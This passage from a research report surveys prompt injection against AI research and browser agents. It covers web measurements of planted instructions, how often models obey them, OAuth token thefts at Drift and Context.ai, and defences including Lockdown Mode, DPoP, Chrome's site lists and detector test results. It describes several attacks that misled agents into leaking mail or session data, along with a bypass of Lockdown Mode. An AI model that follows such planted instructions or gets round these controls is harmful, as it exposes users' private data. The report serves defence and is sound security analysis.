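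A secret in the prompt is easier to steal than one in a mailbox. In ShadowLeak, the agent had to find the employee's details in another message before sending them out. The 88.1% in the eBay study covers only the equivalent of that final step. The Agent-Fence tests used simulated permissions, so they can show whether an agent attempts a forbidden action, but not whether Gmail or Google Drive would have accepted it.

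Several of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated on products also have no measured rate. The experiments don't show how often a planted email makes an agent search the rest of a mailbox, how often a browser agent misuses an open session, or whether an agent that starts automatically when a message arrives is easier to mislead than one that a user starts. They also don't test attacks that show an agent one page and human visitors another, which would let a poisoned source look innocent to a reader who checks the citation. Luo and colleagues found no study of that method among the 34 they reviewed.

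None of the 34 studies poisoned web content and traced its effect on the final report of a commercial deep research product. Publishing hostile pages for such a test could harm other people who find them. Dong and colleagues left out commercial agents because their method requires control of the search tool, and Lan and colleagues left them out to avoid breaking the providers' terms of service. The companies that operate these products could run such tests on private copies of the web with test accounts.

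## Evidence from real use: injected pages and stolen tokens

In most of the experiments, the agent always encounters a hostile page, but in real use it has to come across one first. Researchers have counted some of the ordinary web pages where people have put instructions for AI systems, but each such page is only evidence of an attempt. Thieves have also taken OAuth tokens from companies that store them for customers, and some of the victims have come forward. Figures for one kind of attack can't be used to estimate the other, because a planted instruction works only if a model follows it, while a stolen token gives access to an account without involving a model.

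### Injected instructions on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, using the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Software looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Many were in tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, judging similar ones in groups. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

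About eight pages per million contained an injection. At that rate, an agent that read 100 randomly chosen pages for each report would encounter an injected page about once in 1,240 reports. The actual chance depends on what the user is researching, because agents don't choose pages at random. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains and more common on job listings and shopping sites.

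About 81% of the injections came from the site's own operator. More than half of these were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. An agent that receives only the page's text would never see them. Forum comments and other visitor contributions accounted for just 220 injections, although researchers have used comments to attack Comet and Atlas.

To learn more about what people try to achieve with injections, Khodayari and colleagues added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, bringing the total to 15,387 injections. They searched these services for known phrases, so the added results show what people write but not how common it is.

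| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain data | 13 | 10 |

One injection can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total. The most common wording tells the model to return random numbers. This would not help a thief, but it might annoy a company that scrapes websites to train or run AI systems.

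Of the 13 injections designed to obtain data, nine targeted the model's system prompt (the instructions its developer gave it) and four targeted other secrets. All 13 appeared on a total of ten pages. Even if all ten pages came from Common Crawl, that would be one page in 120 million.

Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after searching for prompt injections in several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Its Gemini model classified the matches, and people checked the results. Most of the injections were pranks, promotion, or attempts to influence AI summaries or keep AI agents away. A small number were attempts to steal data, and the example Google published was a website author's experiment. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

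Injections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Khodayari and colleagues found that many injections are old. About 66% of the injected pages that had an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. Both findings can be correct, because malicious injections can increase while most injections of all kinds stay the same.

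The security company Forcepoint reported live injected pages in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) is more alarming. It draws on Palo Alto Networks' monitoring of web traffic and describes 12 cases. One scam page advertising military glasses contained 24 attempts to get an AI advertising reviewer to approve it. Another page was written to make an agent start a Google login and subscribe the user to a paid plan. A personal website contained a request for any AI reading it to provide a company's contact data.

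In Unit 42's data, 28.6% of injections sought irrelevant output and 14.2% sought to destroy data. Khodayari and colleagues classified only 157 of their 15,387 injections (about 1%) as planted commands, such as commands to delete files or a database. The two studies used different samples and categories, so their figures can't be reconciled exactly. Khodayari and colleagues also point out that neither Google nor Unit 42 estimated what share of the web contains injections. Unit 42's percentages are shares of the injections it detected, so they don't show how often an agent would encounter one.

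Searching for known phrases misses instructions in other languages, in images or in disguised wording. A hostile site could also show its instructions only to AI agents and give Common Crawl a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound. Common Crawl also excludes pages behind a login and private email, and ShadowLeak reached its target by email. An attacker who wants one company's mail can send one message to one employee without publishing anything.

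### How often models followed real injections

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they had collected worked. They chose 100 with different wording and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked each answer by hand.

Small open models followed the injection in 50 of 1,200 runs (4.2%), and the two closed commercial models did so in 5 of 800 (0.6%). Across all models, injections worked in 3.9% of runs when the page had been reduced to plain text and in 1.1% when the model received the HTML, the code that describes the page's structure. The HTML often reveals that the injected text is hidden from human readers, and this clue is lost in plain text. The comparison makes HTML look somewhat safer than it is, because its length caused errors in about 20%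 of runs.

In six runs, the model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, so a warning in an agent's answer does not prove that the attack failed.

These rates are far below the 88.1% that Lan and colleagues recorded with their small model. Most of the real injections were crude, and nobody had tuned them to a particular agent as Radware did. The models also had no tools, so the test couldn't measure whether an agent would open a web address or search a mailbox.

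### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies' accounts, according to Google's investigators. The tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams. Customers had connected Drift to services such as Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. The attackers took the tokens from the servers behind Drift, so they didn't need to mislead its model.

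Salesloft's account of the route, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, runs as follows:

1. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows.
2. They entered Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider.
3. They obtained the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.
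4. They used these tokens to read the customers' data.

Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account in the first place, CyberScoop reported that September.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. The attackers exported large volumes of records and searched them for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens. This closed the Salesforce connections, but each customer still had to replace any passwords and keys the attackers had found in the records.

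Salesloft at first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Salesforce were unaffected, but on 28 August Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection. The attackers had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could access only accounts connected to Drift. Google revoked the tokens and switched off the connection.

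Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though there is no public evidence that all of them lost data. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). That count is a minimum, since other victims may not have announced a breach or finished investigating.

### Context.ai and Vercel

A similar theft in 2026 began with an AI application used by one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites for other companies. The employee had connected a work Google account to Context.ai's "AI Office Suite" and, according to Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise*, granted "Allow All" permissions.

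A timeline from the security company Trend Micro begins in about February, when malware that steals saved logins infected a Context.ai employee's computer and took credentials, session tokens and OAuth tokens. In about March, an attacker entered Context.ai's Amazon Web Services environment and copied its users' OAuth tokens. The attacker then used the Vercel employee's token to enter that person's Google Workspace account. Wiz describes the infection only as a possible source of the attacker's access.

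According to NHIMG, which runs courses on credentials used by software, Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April, and it affected a limited subset of customers. Someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility, but people linked to the group denied involvement. The attacker remains unidentified.

According to Arcade, an agent security company, a single break-in exposed many users' accounts because Context.ai kept long-lived tokens with broad permissions on its servers, not because of prompt injection or a flaw in a language model or MCP. Arcade has a commercial interest in the subject, but its explanation fits the published sequence of events and applies equally to Drift. Any company that offers connectors has to store similar tokens. OpenAI encrypts its refresh tokens, which protects them if someone steals a copy of the database but gives less protection if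 an attacker controls the program that decrypts them.

### Why a stolen token needs no password

Google checks the password and any second factor before it issues a token, but afterwards the token works for whoever presents it. A thief who copies the token therefore doesn't need to log in. The chief executive of the security company Polygraf AI told SecurityBrief UK that the attacker in the Vercel case simply used a valid token within its permissions.

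An attacker usually can't use a stolen refresh token without a secret that belongs to the application. But an attacker who controls the application's servers may find both there.

Changing the account password doesn't reliably cancel tokens the service has already issued. The user or an administrator has to revoke the connection, and may not think to do so for an application that nobody has opened in months. At Vercel, the damage also depended on the "Allow All" permission, since a token limited to one calendar would not have given access to the employee's mail or files.

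### Disputed reports of victims

None of the web measurement studies identifies anyone who lost data because an agent followed instructions injected into a page. Unit 42 calls the technique "actively weaponized", but knows of no confirmed real-world success against an AI advertising reviewer, the target of its most elaborate example.

A stronger claim appears in *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The model-written summary says that "incidents of data theft had already occurred" when OpenAI patched the flaw in December 2025, but it gives no victim or date for them. The entry's explanation refers to an article about how the vulnerabilities "have been exploited", which could also describe researchers stealing their own test data. The explanation has too little detail to tell which, and the OECD warns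 readers not to treat the text as its official view.

The same monitor classed ShadowLeak as an incident. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* reports that "no exploitation was confirmed" and justifies the label on the grounds that the flaw could have led directly to harm. An "incident" label in this monitor therefore doesn't establish that anyone was harmed, and a count of these labels would mix thefts with repaired flaws.

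Cline's case is better documented, since somebody did use a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of its program. However, the link to a planted instruction is likely, not proven, and Cline's agent had no access to anyone's mail.

### Why thefts through an agent may go unrecorded

Drift's customers could check whether the attackers had taken their data. The attackers deleted the jobs that had run their queries, but Salesforce's logs survived. Larsen and colleagues published the program names and network addresses the attackers had used, so customers could search their own logs for them. Many of the addresses belonged to the anonymity network Tor.

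A company whose research agent has been misled has much less evidence to search for. In an attack like ShadowLeak, the mail service receives an ordinary request from the AI provider, and the data leaves without crossing the company's network. The employee receives the expected report, so has no reason to complain.

The provider may hold a record of each address the agent opened. OpenAI says in *Lockdown Mode*, its help page about an optional security setting, that eligible administrators of Enterprise and Edu accounts can review some activity by connected apps, depending on their settings and permissions. The page mentions no such records for personal accounts. An administrator who can see that ChatGPT read an email would still have to work out that a stranger's instruction had caused it.

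The lack of confirmed victims therefore proves little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals are already stealing data through research agents. If such a campaign had only a 5% chance of becoming public, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 49%. If it had a 90% chance, the estimate should fall to about 9%. Without knowing which figure is closer to the truth, nobody can take much reassurance from the lack of reports. It isn't evidence that thefts are happening either, since there would also be no reports if there were no thefts.

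The absence of public reports is somewhat better evidence against large-scale theft than against a few thefts. If each theft independently had a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance that all of them stayed secret would be about 61% for 50 thefts but less than 1% for 500. The thefts might not be independent, because one flaw in a provider's records could hide all of them.

### Judgements of the present risk

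Khodayari and colleagues conclude that injection in web pages is "not yet a dominant threat" but is already widespread enough to deserve attention. Google agrees that the attempts so far are unsophisticated. It expects them to become more numerous and more skilled, because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to reduce their costs. Unit 42 considers the threat more advanced, but it is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against it. Unit 42 has shown that scammers and others with harmful aims are trying the technique, but not that they succeed.

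On its help page, OpenAI asks whether prompt injection is a major risk and answers that it is "a known security risk", without using the word "major". It also says that Lockdown Mode, which disables deep research, isn't intended for everyone. OpenAI therefore seems to consider the risk acceptable for most users, while offering Lockdown Mode to those with the most to lose.

In four of the browser agents that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested at the University of Washington, the main obstacle to theft was the model's resistance to planted instructions. That is a reason to worry even if attacks are rare today. A count of hostile pages doesn't measure how well that resistance would hold against a skilled attacker.

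These judgements are easier to reconcile if we consider different users separately. Someone who researches public topics without connecting any accounts has little private data at risk and, going by the 2025 figures, will rarely encounter an injected page. A company that connects its employees' email has more to lose, and attackers can email those employees directly. The web measurements don't cover attacks sent by email, and the Drift and Context.ai thefts show that criminals already want the kind of access such a company grants.

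## Limits on access and outgoing traffic

A model that resisted one planted instruction may follow the next, so developers also need limits that hold even when the model is completely misled. Ordinary software can enforce these limits by denying the agent access to a tool, token or website, regardless of the model's output.

Some attackers copy a credential and use it elsewhere, as the people who stole Drift's tokens did. Others never obtain the credential but mislead the agent that holds it, as in ShadowLeak. Many standard protections for tokens and cookies stop only the first kind of attacker.

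### Public research first, private data second

OpenAI advises developers to split research on sensitive data into phases. In the web phase, the model can search the web but has no access to private data. In the private phase, it can read the private data but has no web search. The agent that assesses sales leads would then work as follows:

1. The developer's program takes only the company's name from the lead's record and asks the model for public background on that company.
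2. The model searches the web and writes a background report. It may read the attacker's page, with the hidden text asking for the customer's record, but it has no record to send.
3. The program starts the private phase in a fresh context. It gives the model the background report and access to the customer database, but no web search.
4. The model reads the record and writes the assessment.

The model can't leak the record through a search query because it never has the record and a search tool at the same time. Rewording the hidden text can't change this, since the program controls which tools the model gets.

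However, the private phase must have no other way to send data out. If the model can run code there, the code environment must be cut off from the internet. The DNS channel that Check Point Research found in ChatGPT shows that a supposedly isolated environment may still have an outside connection. The hidden text may also survive in the background report and could then make the model put the customer's details into a link or image address in the assessment. Displaying the assessment as plain text, without images or working links, prevents the details from leaking that way, but the hidden text could still distort the assessment itself.

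The web phase also exposes information to the search provider, which can guess a firm's prospective customers if it sees the firm look up 40 companies in a week.

The original leak can happen again if the output of the private phase is used in another web search. Suppose the record shows that the customer wants to replace its payroll software, and the salesperson asks which products are competing for the contract. If the program passes the whole assessment to a new web phase, the model again has private details, text from strangers and a way to send data out. To prevent this, a person can write the new query without private details, or the program can have the model choose from a fixed list of topics. One choice among eight topics reveals at most three bits about the customer.

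Sometimes the agent can avoid a second search by collecting more than it needs in the web phase. One question in the experiment by Gurung and colleagues asked for the year in which Instagram's content share matched a percentage in an internal file. A phased agent can't search for that percentage, but it can collect Instagram's share for every year and find the match when it reads the file. This works only when the developer can foresee which web data the private files will make relevant. An agent that has to follow unexpected leads from a file to the web and back is much less useful under phasing.

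If the agent reads private data first, OpenAI suggests that developers have another model inspect each later request. That model can also make mistakes, so the check is weaker than removing the search tool. Splitting the research into phases also doesn't protect against token theft, because a stolen token for the customer database works regardless of how the agent organises its research.

### Rules for what a tool call may contain

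When an agent needs a tool, software can still restrict what the model puts into it. OpenAI offers companies parameter constraints, which are fixed rules for the inputs to connected apps. For example, an administrator can make an email tool accept only recipients at the company's domain, or stop a Google Drive tool from sharing files with outsiders. ChatGPT receives the rules in advance, so it can explain to the user why a request won't work.

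Another of OpenAI's examples limits email search to messages from approved senders. This could have kept the ShadowLeak email from the agent, as long as the attacker couldn't use or forge an approved address. But the agent would miss enquiries from new customers, and it would still read a hostile message that a colleague had forwarded.

Search queries are harder to restrict because they contain free text. In its developer guide, OpenAI recommends checking tool inputs against a fixed pattern. A pattern could reject the encoded customer record in the sales example, but it would be hard to write one that also rejects queries mentioning the customer's plans in ordinary words.

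Developers can also cap the number of tool calls, which OpenAI presents as a way to control cost and delay. The cap only loosely limits leaks, since 40 visits to ZombieAgent's addresses could still reveal 40 characters.

A parameter constraint limits only the connection it is set on. Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome shared the victim's Drive files through the browser session, so a rule on a Drive connector would not have stopped it. A thief who sends a stolen token directly to Google also bypasses OpenAI's rules.

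### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT users can switch on Lockdown Mode, a ready-made set of limits on outgoing traffic. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for company, education and healthcare plans, and said it was meant for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

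The table combines the rules from OpenAI's help page with details from Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026).

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, so results may be missing or out of date |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web; users can still upload them |
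| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing panel | The user can't approve network access |
| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT can't download them, but users can upload them |
| Connectors on personal accounts | Live access and changes blocked; data already synced to OpenAI was still available at the June launch |
| Connectors in managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
| Memory and shared conversations | Unchanged |
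| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Network access unchanged |

Stored pages protect better than the web-index check, which still lets ChatGPT fetch a live page if its address is already public. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads OpenAI's stored copy, so the attacker's server receives no request. This stops both ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, because the attacker can't see which copies ChatGPT reads.

Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because it restricts the channel for stealing data without relying on an AI system that an attacker could mislead. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the loss of functionality was worthwhile for people at higher risk.

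Planted instructions can still reach ChatGPT through a stored page or an uploaded file and corrupt its answer. OpenAI also warns that data may still leak through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. It advises administrators of managed workspaces not to enable untrusted apps, and not to let trusted apps make changes that an outsider might see. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to send data out, but it gives the model sensitive material that could leak by another route.

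Lockdown Mode does not change how memory works, and users can switch the mode off for a single chat. So if a planted instruction got into memory during a protected chat, it could take effect later in an unprotected one.

Check Point researchers found a way around Lockdown Mode through ChatGPT's web page preview. The preview ran in an isolated frame, but TechRadar reports that it could open a new window outside that frame, where the restrictions no longer applied. According to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*, the victim only had to chat with a custom version of ChatGPT that the attacker had built. In ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop application, the victim's messages then went to the attacker without the victim clicking anything. OpenAI removed the permissions that allowed this on 18 September, and Check Point confirmed that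 its method no longer worked. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) also describes the flaw as patched.

Persuasive text can't change the outcome of a fixed rule, but the rule covers only the channels its designers thought of. The DNS channel was open because the designers hadn't anticipated it. OpenAI finished closing it a week after announcing Lockdown Mode, and it is unclear whether the channel would have worked in that mode.

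In the February announcement, OpenAI said it disables some features entirely when it can't give strong guarantees that don't depend on the model's judgement. Lockdown Mode disables deep research, although OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep a restricted version. This is good evidence that the full product conflicts with firm limits on outgoing traffic.

The absence of deep research in Lockdown Mode does not prove that a safer research agent is impossible. ChatGPT can still search stored pages in that mode, and developers can restrict their own research agents' search tool to stored copies. OpenAI could perhaps have offered deep research on stored pages without connected accounts, but may have decided that too few people would want it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research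 features useful.

Lockdown Mode doesn't address stolen credentials either. Someone who has copied a Gmail token can use it without going through ChatGPT.

### Making a stolen token less useful

Most protections for OAuth tokens assume that somebody will eventually steal one. They do much less against an attacker who misleads the agent.

| Measure | Against a thief with a copied token | Against someone who misleads the agent | Cost |
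|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scopes | Limit what the thief can do | Limit the agent in the same way | More consent pages, and tasks that fail for lack of access |
| Short-lived access tokens | End access soon, unless the thief can also use the refresh token | No effect, since the software renews the token | Little that the user notices |
| Revocation | Ends access once the service enforces it | Also ends access, if anyone notices the attack | The user has to reconnect |
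| A broker that holds the tokens | Keeps tokens out of the model's context, but the broker may be attacked | Allows any request within its rules | The user has to trust the broker |
| Tokens bound to a key | Make the token useless without the key | No effect, since the software has the key | The application and the service both need to support it |

Narrow scopes are the only measure in the table that limits both attackers in advance. An attacker who misleads an agent can't make it send phishing messages through a connection that only allows it to read mail. But ShadowLeak needed only permission to read mail, and an agent can't research a user's mail without that permission.

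Scopes and other permissions also need maintenance. OpenAI lets administrators enable an app's read and write actions separately. If an administrator selects all read actions, ChatGPT also enables any read actions the app gains later. If the administrator selects all read and write actions, ChatGPT enables new actions of both kinds. An app's permissions may therefore widen over time unless the administrator has turned this setting off.

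A company can also register its email domain with OpenAI so that ChatGPT rejects attempts to link a corporate account to an employee's personal workspace. This wouldn't have prevented the Vercel breach, in which an employee connected a work account to another company's application.

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen access token. If a token lasts an hour and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief can use it for 30 minutes on average. The thefts from Salesforce through Drift went on for ten days, but an attack through a misled agent may need only a few minutes within a single research run, so a short lifetime may not stop it.

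Some services also replace the refresh token each time an application uses it, and OpenAI says its software stores the replacement. If a thief and the application both try to use the same refresh token, the service can detect the repeat and cancel the connection. The service can detect the theft only after both have tried, so the thief may have time to read some mail first.

How much theft revocation prevents depends on how soon someone detects the attack. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens 12 days after the first thefts from Salesforce, which ended the attackers' access but couldn't recover the copied records. Some services accept an access token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked, so a short token lifetime makes revocation more effective.

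A token broker is a program that keeps the tokens and makes requests for the agent, as OpenAI's connector software does. A broker can also enforce rules such as the parameter constraints, but it collects many users' tokens in one place, as Drift and Context.ai did. OpenAI lets companies manage the master encryption keys. If a company withdraws a key, data encrypted under that key becomes unreadable, but this doesn't cancel any token a thief has already copied.

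### Tokens bound to a key

Under DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, an application that presents an access token must also prove that it holds a particular private key. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, defined DPoP in RFC 9449 in 2023. It works as follows:

1. The application creates a private key and a matching public key.
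2. When the application exchanges the authorization code for a token, it sends the public key and a proof signed with the private key. The authorization server ties the token to the public key.
3. With each later request, the application sends the token and a new signed proof. The proof includes the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The service checks that the signature comes from the key tied to the token and that the other details match the request.

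A thief who has only the token can't produce the signature. A stolen proof is also of little use, because it applies to one type of request at one address and the service can reject it if it is old or repeated. But the proof doesn't cover the body of the request or the search terms in a web address. It also shows only that the right application sent the request, not that the user wanted it. If a planted instruction makes an agent search the mailbox, the agent's software signs that request like any other.

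Whether DPoP would have stopped the Drift thefts depends on where Drift would have kept its keys. The attackers had entered Drift's cloud environment, so they might have copied the keys along with the tokens. Keeping the keys in hardware that never releases them would have prevented the copying. The attackers could then have misused the connections only while they controlled Drift's servers, so shutting them out would have ended the thefts.

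ChatGPT has a related protection for companies that run their own MCP servers. When ChatGPT connects, OpenAI can present a certificate that identifies it, using a method called mutual TLS. A server that requires this certificate will reject connections from a thief using a stolen token on another computer. The certificate identifies ChatGPT, not the individual user, so the server still has to check the token.

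Standards for agent identity add a record of which agent is acting for which user. With the IETF's OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a broker can swap a user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. A mail service could then treat the agent differently from the user, for example by refusing to show it login codes. A thief could also do less with the narrower token. A misled agent would still pass the identity check, because the token names it, but the stricter rules would apply.

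### Separate profiles and logged-out browsing

A browser profile has its own cookies, history and saved passwords. If a user runs an agent in a new profile and logs in there only to a news archive, the agent can't reach the bank and email sessions in the everyday profile, provided it can act only through the new one. This holds even if the agent follows every planted instruction. The user has to log in again to anything the agent needs, and may be tempted to add accounts until the new profile is logged in to most of the same services as the everyday one.

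Email is the account most worth leaving out of an agent's separate browser profile, since Zenity's researchers used login codes in one mailbox to take over accounts elsewhere. A separate profile doesn't stop an agent from opening files or running programs on the computer, as Comet did in Zenity's attacks. It also gives little protection against malware, which may be able to read the cookies of every profile on the computer.

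Logged-out browsing goes further by giving the agent no sessions. Websites treat the agent as an anonymous visitor, so an attacker who plants instructions on a page has no account to misuse and no login cookie to steal. The agent also can't read subscription sites or private documents. It can still leak whatever the user put in the request, and if it runs on the user's own computer, it may reach devices on the home or office network.

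### Cookies bound to a device

Chrome can make a copied login cookie expire quickly by tying the session to the user's computer. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains that at login Chrome creates a private key in the computer's security hardware, from which it can't be exported. The website then issues short-lived cookies, and Chrome has to prove that it still has the key to get a new one.

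With Device Bound Session Credentials, malware that copies a session cookie to another computer can use it only until the cookie expires. Rubery tells site developers in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* that they can use the feature to verify throughout a session that the user is on the same device. Google made the feature generally available in Chrome on Windows on 28 May 2026 and turned it on by default for its Workspace customers, according to its *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026).

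Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in session theft for the sessions Google protected this way, but give no figures. Each website has to implement the protection before its users benefit, and in April Google was still working on support for macOS, company single sign-on and devices without suitable hardware. Malware that stays on the computer may also be able to use the open session without copying the cookie to another machine.

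A bound session would also reduce the risk from exported cookie files such as those OpenAI offered to Atlas users, because the cookies would soon stop working on a thief's computer. Cookies copied to a cloud browser would stop working too, so the user would have to log in again there.

The feature would not have stopped Zenity's coffee email attack, because the attacker's program ran in the victim's browser, where Chrome would have renewed the Gmail cookie as usual. Anyone who misleads a browser agent can likewise act through the victim's device.

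### Chrome's limits on which sites an agent may use

Google has designed a limit on which websites Chrome's agent can use, and it applies whether or not the user is logged in. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of websites for each task. The agent can read sites on the read-only list, and can read, click and type on sites on the read-writable list. Chrome hides content from unlisted sites from the model, including advertisements and other frames. Before the agent can visit a new site, a separate check decides whether the site is relevant to the task. The check receives no web page content, so instructions on a hostile page can't reach it directly.

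Such a limit could prevent an attack like Brave's on Comet, in which a Reddit comment sent the agent to Perplexity and Gmail. The agent didn't need either site to summarise a Reddit thread. If Chrome did not add them to the sites the agent could access, the agent would have no login code to post, even if it fully accepted the comment's instructions.

The browser enforces the lists, but a model helps decide what goes on them, so an attacker may trick the agent into proposing a site that looks relevant. Zenity misled an agent in this way by presenting the attacker's goal as part of the user's task. The check would have to detect the deception from limited information about the proposed visit.

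Even when an agent is only allowed to read a site, the URL it requests can send private data to that site. Chrome therefore restricts URLs written by the model to known public ones. This restriction resembles OpenAI's web-index check, and an attacker may be able to get around Chrome's version in the same way.

These limits are harder to apply to research than to shopping. A shopping task may need a recipe site and a supermarket's site, but the research agents Jeong and colleagues studied visited 70 to 140 domains for one request. Strict checks would interrupt the research or leave out useful sources, but loosening them would let in more hostile pages. Parker expects to adjust the checks to reduce unnecessary friction.

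Google's first version was also simpler than the full design, since it tracked only the read-writable list. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found early in 2026 that Gemini in Chrome could read a frame from another site. Berschadski wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026) that Chrome limits an agent to sites strictly relevant to its task, but didn't mention separate lists for reading and writing.

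According to Parker, Chrome's agent also needs the user's confirmation before it opens certain banking or medical sites, which Chrome identifies from a list, and before it signs in with a saved password. It is designed to pause before making purchases or sending messages, though it may not recognise every such action.

Limits on which sites an agent can access can't separate a hostile email from a private one in the same Gmail mailbox, because both come from the same site. They also don't cover everything an agent can reach outside the web. Parker says Chrome checks other tools separately. However, the day after Berschadski's article appeared, Zenity presented an attack on Gemini in Chrome that still reached programs on the victim's computer.

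## Tests of model training, monitors and data-flow controls

Besides limiting what an agent can reach, developers try to make models ignore hostile text, and they use a person or a second model to try to catch any resulting harmful action. Others track where each piece of data came from so that ordinary software can refuse to send it to the wrong place. Data tracking can still work when the model has been misled, but it is the hardest of these defences to adapt to research tasks.

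### Training and detectors

Developers train a model to resist planted instructions by giving it tasks in which a page or an email contains them and rewarding it for continuing with the user's request. A detector is separate software that checks what a tool returns and flags text that looks like an instruction before the model acts on it.

OpenAI published early figures in January 2025 in its system card for Operator, an agent that used websites through a remote browser. Across 31 test scenarios, planted instructions misled the model 62% of the time without protection and 23% of the time with OpenAI's mitigations.

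Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, gives more recent and more detailed results. The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when both models could reason at length before acting. The browser tests used a detector and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, a combination Anthropic calls auto mode. The other tests used only the detector. "Computer use" means operating a desktop by looking at the screen and clicking.

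| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, safeguards on | Opus 5, safeguards off | Opus 5, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 129 | 10 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.54% | 0.25% |

The percentages are shares of all attempts, which can hide a weakness in one scenario. Every successful attack on Opus 5 in the computer-use tests came from one of the 14 scenarios. With safeguards off, about 15 of the 200 attempts in that scenario succeeded (7.5%). An attacker who found a similar situation in a real product would succeed much more often than the average rate.

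A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to mislead. In the browser tests without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time, compared with 0.93% for the less capable Sonnet 5. Longer reasoning had no consistent effect. It made Opus 4.8 safer in the coding tests but easier to mislead in the browser tests.

Detectors also vary in quality. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic's old safeguards lowered the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

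With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in 1,290 attempts across 129 scenarios, which is the zero in the browser row. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the result would still be compatible with about 2% of scenarios being vulnerable. They were not a random sample, and the result covers only Anthropic's own software with its strongest safeguards.

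The results also depend on how far the attackers adapted to Opus 5. In the coding tests, Anthropic used a tool from the security company Gray Swan that had refined its attacks against earlier models. In the computer-use tests, the tool refined its attacks directly on the test cases. Anthropic calls the browser test adaptive too, but describes environments that already contained attacks by professional testers. It doesn't say whether those testers rewrote their attacks after auto mode blocked them.

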